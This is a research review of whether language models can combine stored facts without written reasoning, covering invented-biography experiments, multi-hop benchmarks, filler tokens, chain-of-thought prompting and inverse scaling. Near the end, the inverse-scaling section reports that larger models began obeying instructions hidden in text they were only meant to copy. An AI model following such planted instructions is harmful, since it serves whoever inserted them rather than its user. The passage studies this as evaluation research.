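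The models could quickly learn to output a stored fact under a new name, which Allen-Zhu and Li count as rephrasing, but not to sort it into a group with unrelated facts, so retrieving the fact was not the main obstacle. Having more majors to spread the practice over does not fully explain the difficulty with them either. With 50,000 examples, each major came up about 500 times, and the model closed 15% of the gap between chance and a perfect score on the five-way question, whereas with 5,000 examples, each month came up about 400 times, and it closed 35% of the gap on parity.

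### GPT-4 on real people

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 in the summer of 2023, on 4,779 people with Wikipedia biographies. GPT-4 gave their birth dates correctly 99% of the time. When told to answer only yes or no, it was right about whether the birth month was even 50.7% of the time. It correctly said which of two people was born earlier for 81.6% of all pairs, but for only 71.1% of pairs born between 1900 and 1950 and 52.3% of pairs born between 1900 and 1910. In the examples they print, GPT-4 corrected its mistakes once it had written out the dates.

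They suggest that the falling scores reflect how much relevant text was in GPT-4's training data. A simpler explanation is that rough dates are enough to work out who was born first in most pairs, but not when both people were born in the same decade.

These results are suggestive but not controlled, as Allen-Zhu and Li acknowledge, because they couldn't check how many similar questions were in GPT-4's training data. Models can also misread the wording of parity questions. In an example from *Rephrase and Respond* (2023), GPT-4 correctly dated Barack Obama's birth to August 4, 1961, and then called this "an even date but an odd day". But "even month" is less ambiguous, and such misreadings wouldn't explain why models also had trouble with questions about the invented people.

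### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

GPT-4 could say whether two numbers no larger than 12 had an even sum, without writing the sum. This looks harder than telling whether a birth month is even or odd, but the two numbers were in the prompt, while a birth month is stored in the weights.

To produce a token, a model passes its input once through a fixed stack of layers. A number in the prompt is available from the first layer, so the whole stack can work on it. But the model has to recall a birth month from the person's name, and only the layers after that point can compute its parity. Once the model has written "October", the month is part of the input, so the next pass can use it from the first layer.

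This would matter most if models retrieve facts late, and Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, found that they can. They trained small models on the same kind of invented biographies and fitted a decoder to each layer to measure, in bits, how much information about the stored facts it could read out. A birth city chosen from 200 carries log₂ 200 = 7.64 bits, and the readable information is that figure minus the decoder's average prediction error, also in bits. In ordinary single-pass models that had learned facts about 20,000 people, half of the information that would eventually be readable had appeared 65% of the way through the layers. That point came at 83% with 50,000 people and at 92%, between the last two layers, with 100,000.

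A model like that has almost no layers left to process the fact. It could perhaps still attach a new name to the fact at the end, which would fit the results on numbering majors. However, Massoli and colleagues did not test parity. Their models were also a quarter as wide as Allen-Zhu and Li's, so 100,000 people took up more of their capacity, and the larger model may have retrieved its facts earlier.

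Looped models also provide evidence that depth matters. They run the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that models could store about two bits per parameter with or without looping, but that looping greatly improved modular arithmetic without written steps. In the hardest setting, a three-layer model scored 11.0%, and the same design looped four times scored 92.2%. An ordinary 12-layer model, which uses as much computation as the looped model but has four times as many distinct layers, scored 34.8%.

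Models can sometimes use facts in their weights more easily than facts in the prompt. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes several cases in which models successfully used facts in their weights, including models that found paths through a memorized network of 200 points. In one of the studies it covers, a model succeeded at a task when the facts were in its weights but struggled when they were in the prompt. The difficulty evidently depends on how the facts were learned and what the task requires, as well as where the facts are.

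### Other reasons why writing helps

The order in which a model first read the parts of a fact can affect what it can retrieve. Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies give dates in the American order, with the year last. According to the conference slides for *Physics of Language Models*, a model that gave full birth dates with 100% accuracy gave the year alone with only 20%. It seems to have learned to produce the year after the month and day. In such a case, writing out the full date first helps, even though the question requires no judgement about the year.

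Models may also store the same fact separately for different kinds of questions. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 facts through the training of two OLMo models, asking for each fact in six formats, such as an open question, multiple choice and a true-or-false statement. If all the formats drew on one store, a model that had a fact in one format should have it in every other format it could handle. In about half of the cases they could test, the model did not (47.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 50.3% for the 32-billion-parameter one).

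They then looked for the internal components that a model needed for one fact in one format, and switched them off. On questions about which country a landmark is in, this cut the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B's direct answers by 20–72%, depending on the format, but cut it by only 12–30% when the model wrote a chain of thought. Switching off components belonging to a different format affected chains of thought more than direct answers, cutting accuracy by 11–31% and at most 8% respectively. Written reasoning therefore seems to use copies of a fact that a direct answer doesn't. Similarly, a model might have poor access to a birth month when answering a parity question, even if it can easily state the month. That would explain why practice at recall didn't help Allen-Zhu and Li's models, but nobody has run this test on parity.

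The extra tokens may also help by giving the model more computation, regardless of their content. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested this on questions that mostly require a single fact. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Repeating the sentence worked better than writing it once, so the additional computation contributed. Real reasoning worked better still, largely because the model recalled related facts before answering.

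Allen-Zhu and Li had tried something similar by putting a row of dots before the answer, and saw no noticeable difference. In their small models, then, the improvement came from writing out the month. Gemini may differ because it has had extensive training in producing text before it answers, which their models had not.

### Would a larger model still need the hint?

Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) report in *Physics of Language Models*, a shortened conference version, that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B still failed on questions of this kind in October 2024, and that Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 failed later. They suggest that the limits may be universal and "not easily overcome by scaling". The reported failures are individual wrong answers, which show that a model can fail but not how often it does.

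In the controlled experiment, even a very small model could learn month parity, with direct answers reaching 95.3% accuracy. The conference slides give the direct score as 50%, equal to guessing, but none of the published parity results is that low. The experiment found that the model had poor sample efficiency, needing far more examples than the task seems to require. Sample efficiency can vary by model. A Llama design of the same size reached 86.3% after 10,000 examples, ten points more than the GPT-2 design.

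The largest models in the comparison experiments were only about 5.5 times bigger, at roughly 470 million parameters, and Allen-Zhu and Li didn't test them on month parity. They gave a Mistral design of this size questions that compare or subtract two people's majors or days of birth, with up to 2.5 million training examples:

| Direct answers | Chance | 50,000 examples | 1 million | 2.5 million |
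|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose day of birth is later in the month | 51.8% | 66.7% | 82.3% | 87.0% |
| Whose major is luckier | 50.5% | 51.4% | 63.8% | 69.7% |
| Difference between days of birth | 3.6% | 4.4% | 35.1% | 49.9% |
| Difference between majors | 1% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% |

Only the last row is flat. Accuracy at comparing majors reached 69.7% with 2.5 million examples, which is well above chance and was still rising, although Allen-Zhu and Li write that it barely beats guessing. The failure at subtracting majors is real, because the same model scored 78.9% when it wrote the majors first.

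The table doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because the larger model also had to learn about 5 million people instead of 100,000, or roughly nine times as many per parameter. Massoli and colleagues found that retrieval happens later under heavier loads, which could have cancelled any benefit from the extra size. A proper test would keep the people and the training fixed and vary only the model's size.

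Their measurements also give some reason to expect deeper models to do better. In ordinary models with 88 layers, half of the readable information had appeared by 88% of the way through at the latest, provided the width stayed the same. That left about ten layers after that point, compared with less than one in the 11-layer model with 100,000 people. Retrieval can also happen earlier. When Massoli and colleagues trained looped models to give the answer after every loop, nearly all of the information was readable after the first one. Allen-Zhu and Li acknowledge in their slides that preparing the pretraining data differently might fix the problem.

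Evidence from full-sized models is mixed. PaLM 2's direct answers on year parity did not improve with size. Elhelo and colleagues compared models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters and found that facts failed to carry over between formats about equally often in both. Under a stricter standard for having learned a fact, however, the failure rate was 49.2% for the smaller model and 33.5% for the larger. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) cites work in which larger models got worse at combining facts because they relied more on memorized shortcuts. By contrast, Gekhman and colleagues found that the more capable of their three models gained less from reasoning, which suggests that they were already better at using their stored knowledge.

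Tests on newer models also provide evidence against a fixed limit on what language models can do with a fact before writing it down. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of questions that require using one stored fact to look up another, without writing out its reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on questions of this type. These models differ from their predecessors in training as well as size, so the improvement can't be attributed to scale alone.

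## Chaining facts without writing the steps, 2024 to 2026

Answering the year-parity question directly is a simple case of latent multi-hop reasoning, in which a model combines two or more steps without writing the intermediate result. For example, to name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", a model must first recall that Stevie Wonder sang it. Models have become better at answering such questions directly. On one set of two-fact questions, GPT-4, released in 2023, got about one in ten right, and Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, got six in ten. But larger models do only slightly better than smaller ones of the same family, so size alone may explain little of this progress.

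### Watching the two hops inside a model

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for the two steps inside LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They built 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", covering 52 combinations of relations. They call the item that links the two facts, here Stevie Wonder, the bridge entity.

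The first hop is to identify the bridge entity, such as Stevie Wonder for "the singer of 'Superstition'". At each token, every layer of a model passes a list of numbers to the next layer, and the last layer's numbers determine the probabilities for the next token. Yang and colleagues took the numbers from an earlier layer at the end of that phrase and converted them to probabilities as if that layer were the last. They used the probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder" to measure how strongly the model recalled him. They then replaced the song with "Thriller", which he did not sing, and counted how often, across such pairs of prompts, recall was stronger with the right song. For a model that made no connection between song and singer, this would happen about half the time.

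The second hop is to use the bridge entity to find the answer. For this, Yang and colleagues compared the model's next-token probabilities after the two-hop prompt, p₂, with those after "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", p₁:

consistency = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)

H is the cross-entropy, which is large when one set of probabilities predicts the other badly, so consistency is high when the model completes both prompts similarly. They calculated whether consistency would rise if the layer's numbers were changed very slightly in the direction that most strengthened the recall of Stevie Wonder. If recalling him had nothing to do with the answer, the change would raise consistency about half the time.

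The table gives the share of prompts that passed each test, at whichever layer gave the highest share.

| Test | Chance | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, with the song changed | 50% | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, with the relation changed | 50% | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 50% | 64% | 65% | 61% |

In the second row, "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'" might replace "the singer of 'Superstition'". The first hop improves with model size on both versions, but the second hop does not. Yang and colleagues suggest that size alone may not improve latent reasoning much. They connect this with an earlier finding by Ofir Press and colleagues that, as models grew, they improved faster at recalling single facts than at combining them.

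The flat second hop is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test records only whether stronger recall would help, not how much it would help or whether the model answers correctly. A 70-billion-parameter model that already recalls Stevie Wonder strongly may gain less from stronger recall. The averages also hide large differences between types of question. On questions about the president of the country with a given national anthem, all three models passed the second-hop test more than 80% of the time.

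### Questions without shortcuts

Counting correct answers can also mislead, because a model can be right without combining any facts. Scarlett Johansson was born in 1984, when the United States hosted the Summer Olympics. When asked which country hosted them in the year she was born, a model might answer "United States" only because it associates her with that country.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a test called SOCRATES to exclude such cases. They couldn't see most models' training text, so they searched 4.8 billion public documents and kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared in the same document. For each model, they also dropped questions that it answered correctly with the subject's name removed, and those where it wrote out the intermediate fact. They scored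 a model's direct answers only on questions where it answered correctly about each of the two facts separately.

They tested 41 models on 7,232 questions. These are the results for the two best:

| Bridge entity | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| A country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| A year | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All questions | 8.4% | 7.6% |

With a chain of thought, GPT-4o scored 92.8% across all questions. The overall scores for direct answers are low mostly because 96% of the questions in SOCRATES have a year as the intermediate answer. With an even mix of country and year questions, both models would have scored about 45% when answering directly.

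Nobody has fully explained the gap between countries and years. Yang and colleagues suspect that training text more often presents facts about a country together, or already combined. Inside a smaller model, Mistral 7B, they also found signs of the bridge entity more often when it was a country than a year, so the gap may come partly from the first hop.

Yang and colleagues also found good evidence that the successes are real. The developers of OLMo 7B published its training text in order, along with snapshots from throughout pretraining. Yang and colleagues found 110 questions where the model could at some point recall both facts and didn't seem to be guessing. It answered 13 of these correctly at some point, although the subject and the answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. In 12 of the 13 cases, it learned the separate facts first and began combining them later.

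The larger model did better in every family that Yang and colleagues compared, but not by much. On questions where both models knew the facts, GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by 6.7 points and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4. Size helped much more when the models wrote a chain of thought.

### Teaching models new facts to combine

The surest way to rule out shortcuts is to invent the facts, as Allen-Zhu and Li did with their biographies. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, did this with models that were already pretrained. They made up 693 pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 30 wordings of each fact. For 450 of the pairs, the training also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so that the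 models could learn to combine the two facts. They tested the models on the other 243 pairs.

The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly and could usually combine them with a chain of thought, but without one their answers were no better than chance. The scoring method doesn't explain this. Balesni and colleagues could measure the loss on the correct answers for two models, and it was about the same as the loss on randomly shuffled answers, so these models had not even begun to favour the right city.

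One possible cause is the order in which a model looks up facts. If the layer that holds Hay's birthplace comes before the one that identifies Hay as Russ's spouse, the model reaches the birthplace too early to use it. But if facts were spread evenly across the layers, about half the pairs would be in a workable order, and accuracy would be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also tried to force the right order in Llama by training the marriages into its early layers and the birthplaces into later ones. Direct answers still failed, and they also failed when the training explicitly rewarded the model for representing the spouse at an intermediate layer.

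The same Llama model answered some questions correctly when both facts appeared in one training document or in the prompt. It could also combine a new fact with one it had learned in pretraining. For instance, Balesni and colleagues taught it that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 such sets of facts, the model recalled the new fact more than 99% of the time and the old one about 65% of the time, and its direct answers to the combined questions were right about 20% of the time. No text could have connected the invented person with Scala's creator, so the model must have combined the two facts itself.

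Balesni and colleagues don't know why one familiar fact makes such a difference. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* finds evidence that a model has to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions directly, but only once if it can write a chain of thought. This could explain the difference if reading about Scala many times gives a model a second copy of the fact where it can use it, while brief fine-tuning on Hay's birthplace leaves only one. Larger models would then have an advantage, because they have more room for copies. However, training the birthplaces into later layers didn't help, even though it should have put them where the model needed them.

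### Two, three and four hops in newer models

The 60% score for Gemini 3 Pro comes from a January 2026 test that uses real facts. Every question starts from a number, which the model usually has to recall, such as an element's atomic number, a famous person's age at death or a state's number of seats in the US House of Representatives. The model then uses this number to find another fact, such as the element with that atomic number, the US state at that position in the order of joining the union, or the winner of an award in the year 1900 plus the number. Some questions add further steps, such as finding the state's official flower or the award winner's date of birth.

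One two-hop question is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. The model must reply "radon" at once, without first writing "86". For one three-hop question, the model must name the flower of the state whose place in the order of joining the Union equals Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod. Gemini 3 Pro answered the three-hop question correctly.

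Shortcuts are unlikely because hardly anyone would write about Tesla's age and radon together. The test also avoids phrases such as "the 17th US president", which is so familiar that a model can treat it as another name for Andrew Johnson. A model that always gave the most common answer to each type of question would score less than 5%.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
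| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance with four hops.

Missing knowledge did not cause the failures, at least in Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's successor to Opus 4. It got 99.7% of the individual steps right when asked about them separately, and 96.8% of the full questions right when it could reason in writing. It could also chain several steps when the prompt supplied the facts. Given a table of possible answers for each step, with the tables and question repeated, it answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of four-hop questions. Matching entries in tables is easier than recalling facts, so this result fits the evidence from invented biographies that models have particular trouble when they must first retrieve a fact from their weights.

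The scores also depend heavily on which facts the questions use. When the two-hop questions were restricted to elements and the order in which states joined, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52% while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. Gemini's lead shrank from 29 points to one, possibly because Gemini is unusually good at recalling award winners, which the restricted set leaves out. The test is clear evidence that both models beat GPT-4, but much weaker evidence of how far apart they are.

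Google provides no way to switch off Gemini's reasoning, which is a further caveat to its results. The tester gave the model 20 solved examples, began its reply for it, allowed at most 20 tokens, and marked an answer wrong if any reasoning came back with it. Gemini might still have reasoned without showing it, and the tester put the chance that this seriously inflated its scores at slightly under 10%. Its failure on four-hop questions is some evidence against hidden reasoning, since a model that was working through the steps should have answered many of those correctly too.

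### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro got their scores in the table with the help of filler tokens, which are irrelevant tokens that a tester puts between the question and the answer. In this test, the filler tokens were the numbers from 1 to 300. The models did not write these numbers and could not use them to record the intermediate fact, so they still had to answer directly.

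| Model and question | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, two hops | 17% | 31% |
| Opus 4, three hops | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, two hops | 46% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, three hops | 18% | 34% |

A model runs all its layers at every token, including filler, so it can do some extra work on the question at each one, and later tokens can use the results. But each layer can use only what lower layers have produced, at the same token or earlier ones, so the number of layers still limits how many steps the model can do in sequence. Writing down "86" would allow a longer sequence, while 300 filler tokens only let the model do more work in parallel.

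Stating the problem several times worked about as well as filler. This may be partly because a model reads from left to right. When it processes "What element" in the first copy, it has not yet reached the part about Tesla, but in the second copy it can use the whole question from the start.

In a related experiment on competition mathematics, Opus 4.5's accuracy when answering directly rose from 45% without filler to 51% with counting, 50% with a row of dots, and 51% with meaningless Latin-style text. Changing how the prompt described the filler made almost no difference. These results suggest that the gains do not come merely from filler changing how the model interprets the prompt.

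In earlier tests, models released before 2024 couldn't use filler without special training, and a row of dots didn't help Allen-Zhu and Li's small models on birth-month parity. Filler therefore helps only some models, just as chain-of-thought prompts helped only the larger LaMDA models. A test without filler can understate what a newer model can do in a direct answer. But even without filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two hops, compared with GPT-4's 9.7%, so most of the improvement between those models didn't come from filler.

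### Leo Gao's prediction

In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought. Gao turned this into two questions about what models would be able to answer by 2026, and posted them on Manifold, a site where people bet on predictions.

The easier question was to add uranium's atomic number to the mathematician Leonhard Euler's age at death, which gives 92 + 76 = 168. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both got this right in all 128 attempts. The harder question was to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, which is lead (76 + 6 = 82). Gemini 3 Pro was right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without it, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed on every attempt.

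A model might have seen Gao's questions in its training data, so the January 2026 tester also wrote new ones of both types.

| New questions | Opus 4.5, with repeats | Gemini 3 Pro, with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Add two recalled numbers | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Add two recalled numbers and name that element | 7.3% | 36.0% |

The tester concluded that Gao had been wrong and that both bets should be settled as "yes". That is clearly right for the easier question, but the evidence for the harder one is weaker because it comes from a single model. The original bet probably wasn't meant to allow solved examples in the prompt, but the tester also got the right answer from Gemini without them, by writing a longer opening for its reply. The bet also specified temperature 0, at which Gemini tended to reason despite the prompt. At a temperature of 0.3, the tester discarded the replies that contained reasoning,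 and all eight that remained were correct.

The new questions also suggest that models struggle when one step depends on the result of another. The two types of question differ mainly in the final lookup, which is trivial for a model that has written down the sum. Including that lookup cut Opus 4.5's score by 78 points. A model can recall two numbers in parallel, but it can look up the element only after adding them, and by then it may have few layers left. In a separate test, models were also better at adding several recalled numbers than at following a chain with the same number of facts.

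### Newer models and larger models

The rise from 9.7% to 60% took nearly three years, during which developers changed their training data, model designs and methods of further training. They haven't published the number of parameters in GPT-4, Opus 4 or Gemini 3 Pro, so outside researchers can't plot these scores against size. Newer models don't always do better. Opus 4.5, released about six months after Opus 4, scored lower on the multi-hop questions.

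The comparisons that come closest to isolating size show a modest effect. On SOCRATES, larger models did slightly better than smaller ones of the same family. Size wasn't always the only difference between them, and the test may understate its effect because nearly all the questions use a year as the linking fact, and even the best models of 2024 could seldom answer those. Larger LLaMA-2 models improved only on the first hop. GPT-4o failed as completely as Llama 3 8B to combine two newly taught facts, but Balesni and colleagues say it remains unclear how the ability changes with size.

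Pretraining loss seems to be a better guide to reasoning without written steps than release date or parameter count. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this kind of reasoning improves as a base model's loss falls, and that some architecture changes also improve it. A larger model usually has a lower loss, but so does one trained on more text, so this result doesn't show the effect of size alone.

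Architecture may matter a good deal for the newest models. GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on multi-hop questions, and *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report that Astra is a looped transformer. If so, Astra can run its layers several times before it answers, which gives it more of the sequential steps needed to chain lookups.

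### What this suggests about year parity

None of these tests measures whether a model from 2025 or 2026 can say if a celebrity was born in an even or odd year. Yang and colleagues left out questions with only two possible answers because a correct answer might be a guess. The tests therefore don't show directly whether the flat PaLM 2 curve still holds for newer models, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

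Most of the year questions in SOCRATES require a model to recall a person's birth year and use it to retrieve a second fact, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature that year, then answer directly. The best models of 2024 succeeded only about 6% of the time. This result is less discouraging for parity questions, because judging whether a year is odd or even doesn't require retrieving a second fact.

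Gao's easier question is a closer match, since the model has to recall numbers and calculate with them before it writes anything. On new questions that add an element's atomic number to a person's age at death, Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.5% and Opus 4.5 scored 85.1%. Getting such sums right requires getting the last digit right, and the last digit determines whether a number is even. These models would therefore probably do much better on year parity than PaLM 2 Large's 57% under greedy decoding. They might still do worse at parity than at sums, because Allen-Zhu and Li's small models were worse at sorting stored facts into groups than at turning them into numbers. Repeating the original test of 100 names on a current model, with and without filler, would settle the question and take little effort.

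## Benchmark tasks that stay flat or get worse with size until the prompt changes

Changing only the examples in a prompt can make accuracy rise with model size on a task where it had been flat. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested Google's LaMDA models, from 422 million to 137 billion parameters, on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems. All the models scored between 5% and 9% when they answered directly. When the examples in the prompt included written steps, the largest model scored 45%, while the three smallest did worse than before. On other tasks, accuracy falls as models grow, but in some of these cases it rises again with a different prompt or a still larger model.

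### Examples with written steps

Wei, Wang and colleagues added the intermediate steps to each solved question in an ordinary few-shot prompt. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the question is how many he has now. The ordinary prompt gives only the answer, 11. Their version first explains that two cans of three make six balls, and that 5 + 6 = 11. Both prompts end with a new question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. In their illustration, the model answers 27 after the ordinary prompt, but after the version with steps it writes out similar steps, 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answers 9. They wrote eight such examples and used the same eight on nearly all their arithmetic tests.

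These are the MultiArith results for two model families:

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, 422 million | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| LaMDA, 2 billion | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| LaMDA, 8 billion | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| LaMDA, 68 billion | 8.7% | 32.4% |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 7.6% | 44.9% |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 4.2% | 15.8% |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 7.3% | 73.7% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 42.2% | 94.7% |

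Wei, Wang and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting helps only at around 100 billion parameters, but their own results suggest that the threshold can be lower. With chain-of-thought prompting, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model gained 66 points on MultiArith and improved from 9.6% to 29.9% on GSM8K. Accuracy without chain-of-thought prompting also rose in the largest PaLM model, so for that family the prompt made the improvement appear at a smaller size.

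In most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, writing out steps lowered accuracy. The small models wrote fluent but illogical steps, made mistakes in simple sums, or repeated themselves without reaching an answer. They also struggled to copy a procedure demonstrated in the prompt, such as joining the last letters of the words in a name ("Amy Brown" gives "yn"). Writing out steps made no difference on problems that a large model could already solve easily. PaLM 540B scored 94.1% on one-step problems with or without the steps.

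Further tests on the largest LaMDA model help explain why the steps work. On GSM8K, it scored 6.5% with direct answers and 14.3% with a chain of thought. When the examples led it to write a row of dots before its answer, it scored 6.4%, and when they put the reasoning after the answer, it scored 6.1%. The gain therefore depended on writing the steps before the answer, not just on producing extra tokens or having reasoning in the prompt. Newer models, however, can get some benefit from filler tokens.

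The results also depend on who writes the examples. On a coin-flip task, LaMDA 137B scored about 50% with direct answers, 99.6% with one person's chains of thought and 71.4% with another's. Two of the researchers failed to write a prompt that got the model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. Without the third researcher's prompt, the task would have looked impossible for the model even with a chain of thought.

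### BIG-Bench Hard

By 2022, the best models beat the average human rater on 65% of the tasks in BIG-Bench, according to *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023). Suzgun and colleagues (2022) collected 23 of the remaining tasks into a test called BIG-Bench Hard, to see whether chain-of-thought prompting could solve them. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) reports that they first removed tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples or no human scores, and tasks that used neither multiple choice nor exact match. They then removed every task on which some model had already beaten the average human rater.

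GPT-3, PaLM and several other Google models had all scored below the human average on these tasks when asked to answer directly. The selection therefore favoured tasks on which direct answers fail, but which the models may still be able to do. *Watch Your Steps* (2024) notes that about half of the tasks concern language and general knowledge, while the other half can be solved by an exact procedure, such as evaluating a Boolean expression. Each task comes with a prompt containing three worked chains of thought.

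Wei, Wang and colleagues had already tried both kinds of prompt on two of the 23 tasks, though with ten examples of their own. Sports Understanding asks whether a sentence is plausible, such as one in which João Moutinho catches a pass in the NFC championship. It isn't, because Moutinho plays soccer and the NFC championship is in American football. Date Understanding asks for a date that the model must work out from a short description. These are LaMDA's scores:

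| Parameters | Sports, direct | Sports, chain of thought | Dates, direct | Dates, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 422 million | 50.0% | 49.7% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| 2 billion | 49.3% | 57.5% | 8.0% | 6.8% |
| 8 billion | 50.0% | 52.1% | 9.5% | 5.4% |
| 68 billion | 55.2% | 77.5% | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| 137 billion | 59.5% | 85.8% | 21.5% | 26.8% |

The sports question resembles year parity. The model has to recall two facts and compare them, which it does much better after writing them down. The accuracy of direct answers stayed at chance up to 8 billion parameters and rose by less than ten points after that, while accuracy with chain of thought rose steeply. On dates, direct answers were already improving with size, and chain of thought added only about five points for the largest LaMDA model but 16 for PaLM 540B, which rose from 49.0% to 65.3%.

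Two of the smaller GPT-3 models scored exactly 0% on the sports questions when they answered directly. The scoring program probably didn't recognise their replies as answers, which may also have happened with Mistral on year parity.

BIG-Bench Hard is now too easy to separate the best models. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, report that leading models had passed 90% and that developers had stopped reporting scores on it. They also found flaws in it. Eight of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers, and in a task about naming shapes, any drawing with three line commands was a triangle. Their new benchmark replaces each task with a harder version.

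### Tasks on which larger models did worse

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the results of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The contest drew 99 entries, 11 of which won prizes. The organisers tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind that covered five orders of magnitude in training compute. Some were private so that entrants couldn't tailor tasks to them. Human checkers agreed with at least 98% of the answers they sampled from each winning task.

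McKenzie and colleagues suggest four reasons why larger models do worse on some tasks. Larger models memorize familiar text more strongly, so when told to finish "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy", they more often choose "fonder". They may also imitate human errors in their training text, such as common mistakes in logic. Sometimes the examples in the prompt have correct answers but also fit a misleading rule. Finally, a task may contain an easier task, called a distractor, that a model learns to do first.

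Negation QA illustrates the distractor. Its makers took ordinary two-way questions and added "not" after "is". One question asks what a beagle is not a type of, and the options are "dog" and "pigeon". The task has 300 questions, and the chance level is 50%. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested PaLM on it with several prompts:

| Prompt | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
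|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 43.7% | 46.3% | 29.0% | 40.0% |
| One example, answer only | 53.7% | 54.7% | 32.7% | 61.7% |
| The same example with steps | 53.7% | 52.7% | 69.3% | 89.0% |

With no example, the 62-billion-parameter model scored 29%, far below chance. If it ignored the word "not", it was answering the original questions correctly 71% of the time. The fall from 46% to 29% would then reflect an improvement in knowledge, because correct answers to the original questions are scored as wrong.

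A simple model makes this more precise. Suppose that a language model knows the answer to the original question with probability a, and takes account of "not" with probability h, independently of whether it knows the answer. Then

score = h × a + (1 − h) × (1 − a).

A model that knows 71% of the answers (a = 0.71) and never notices the negation (h = 0) scores 29%. If a larger model knew 90% of the answers and noticed the negation 37.5% of the time, it would score 40%, the same as PaLM 540B. When h is one half, the score is 50% for every value of a, so accuracy would stay at chance even if larger models knew more of the answers.

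Wei, Kim and colleagues tested all 11 prize-winning tasks on PaLM, whose largest version had about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. On six tasks, accuracy fell and then rose as model size increased, a pattern they call U-shaped scaling. One task improved at every size, and only four kept getting worse. They suggest that small models can do neither the real task nor the distractor, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large models do the real task. They didn't test this explanation experimentally, but it fits Negation QA well.

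McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of the six U-shaped tasks, including Negation QA, the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest. GPT-4 did well on several of the prize tasks, but it scored below every GPT-3 model on the one with altered quotations. On another task, which tests whether models obey instructions hidden in text they should only copy, performance improved up to about 10²¹ training FLOPs, then declined as larger models began to follow the hidden instructions.

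The starting point of a falling curve can also mislead. In one logical deduction task, the correct answer to every question is "yes". The smallest PaLM model scored 100% and the next one 0%, which reflects which word each model tended to output more than its ability to reason logically. With a worked chain of thought, all four sizes scored above 99%.

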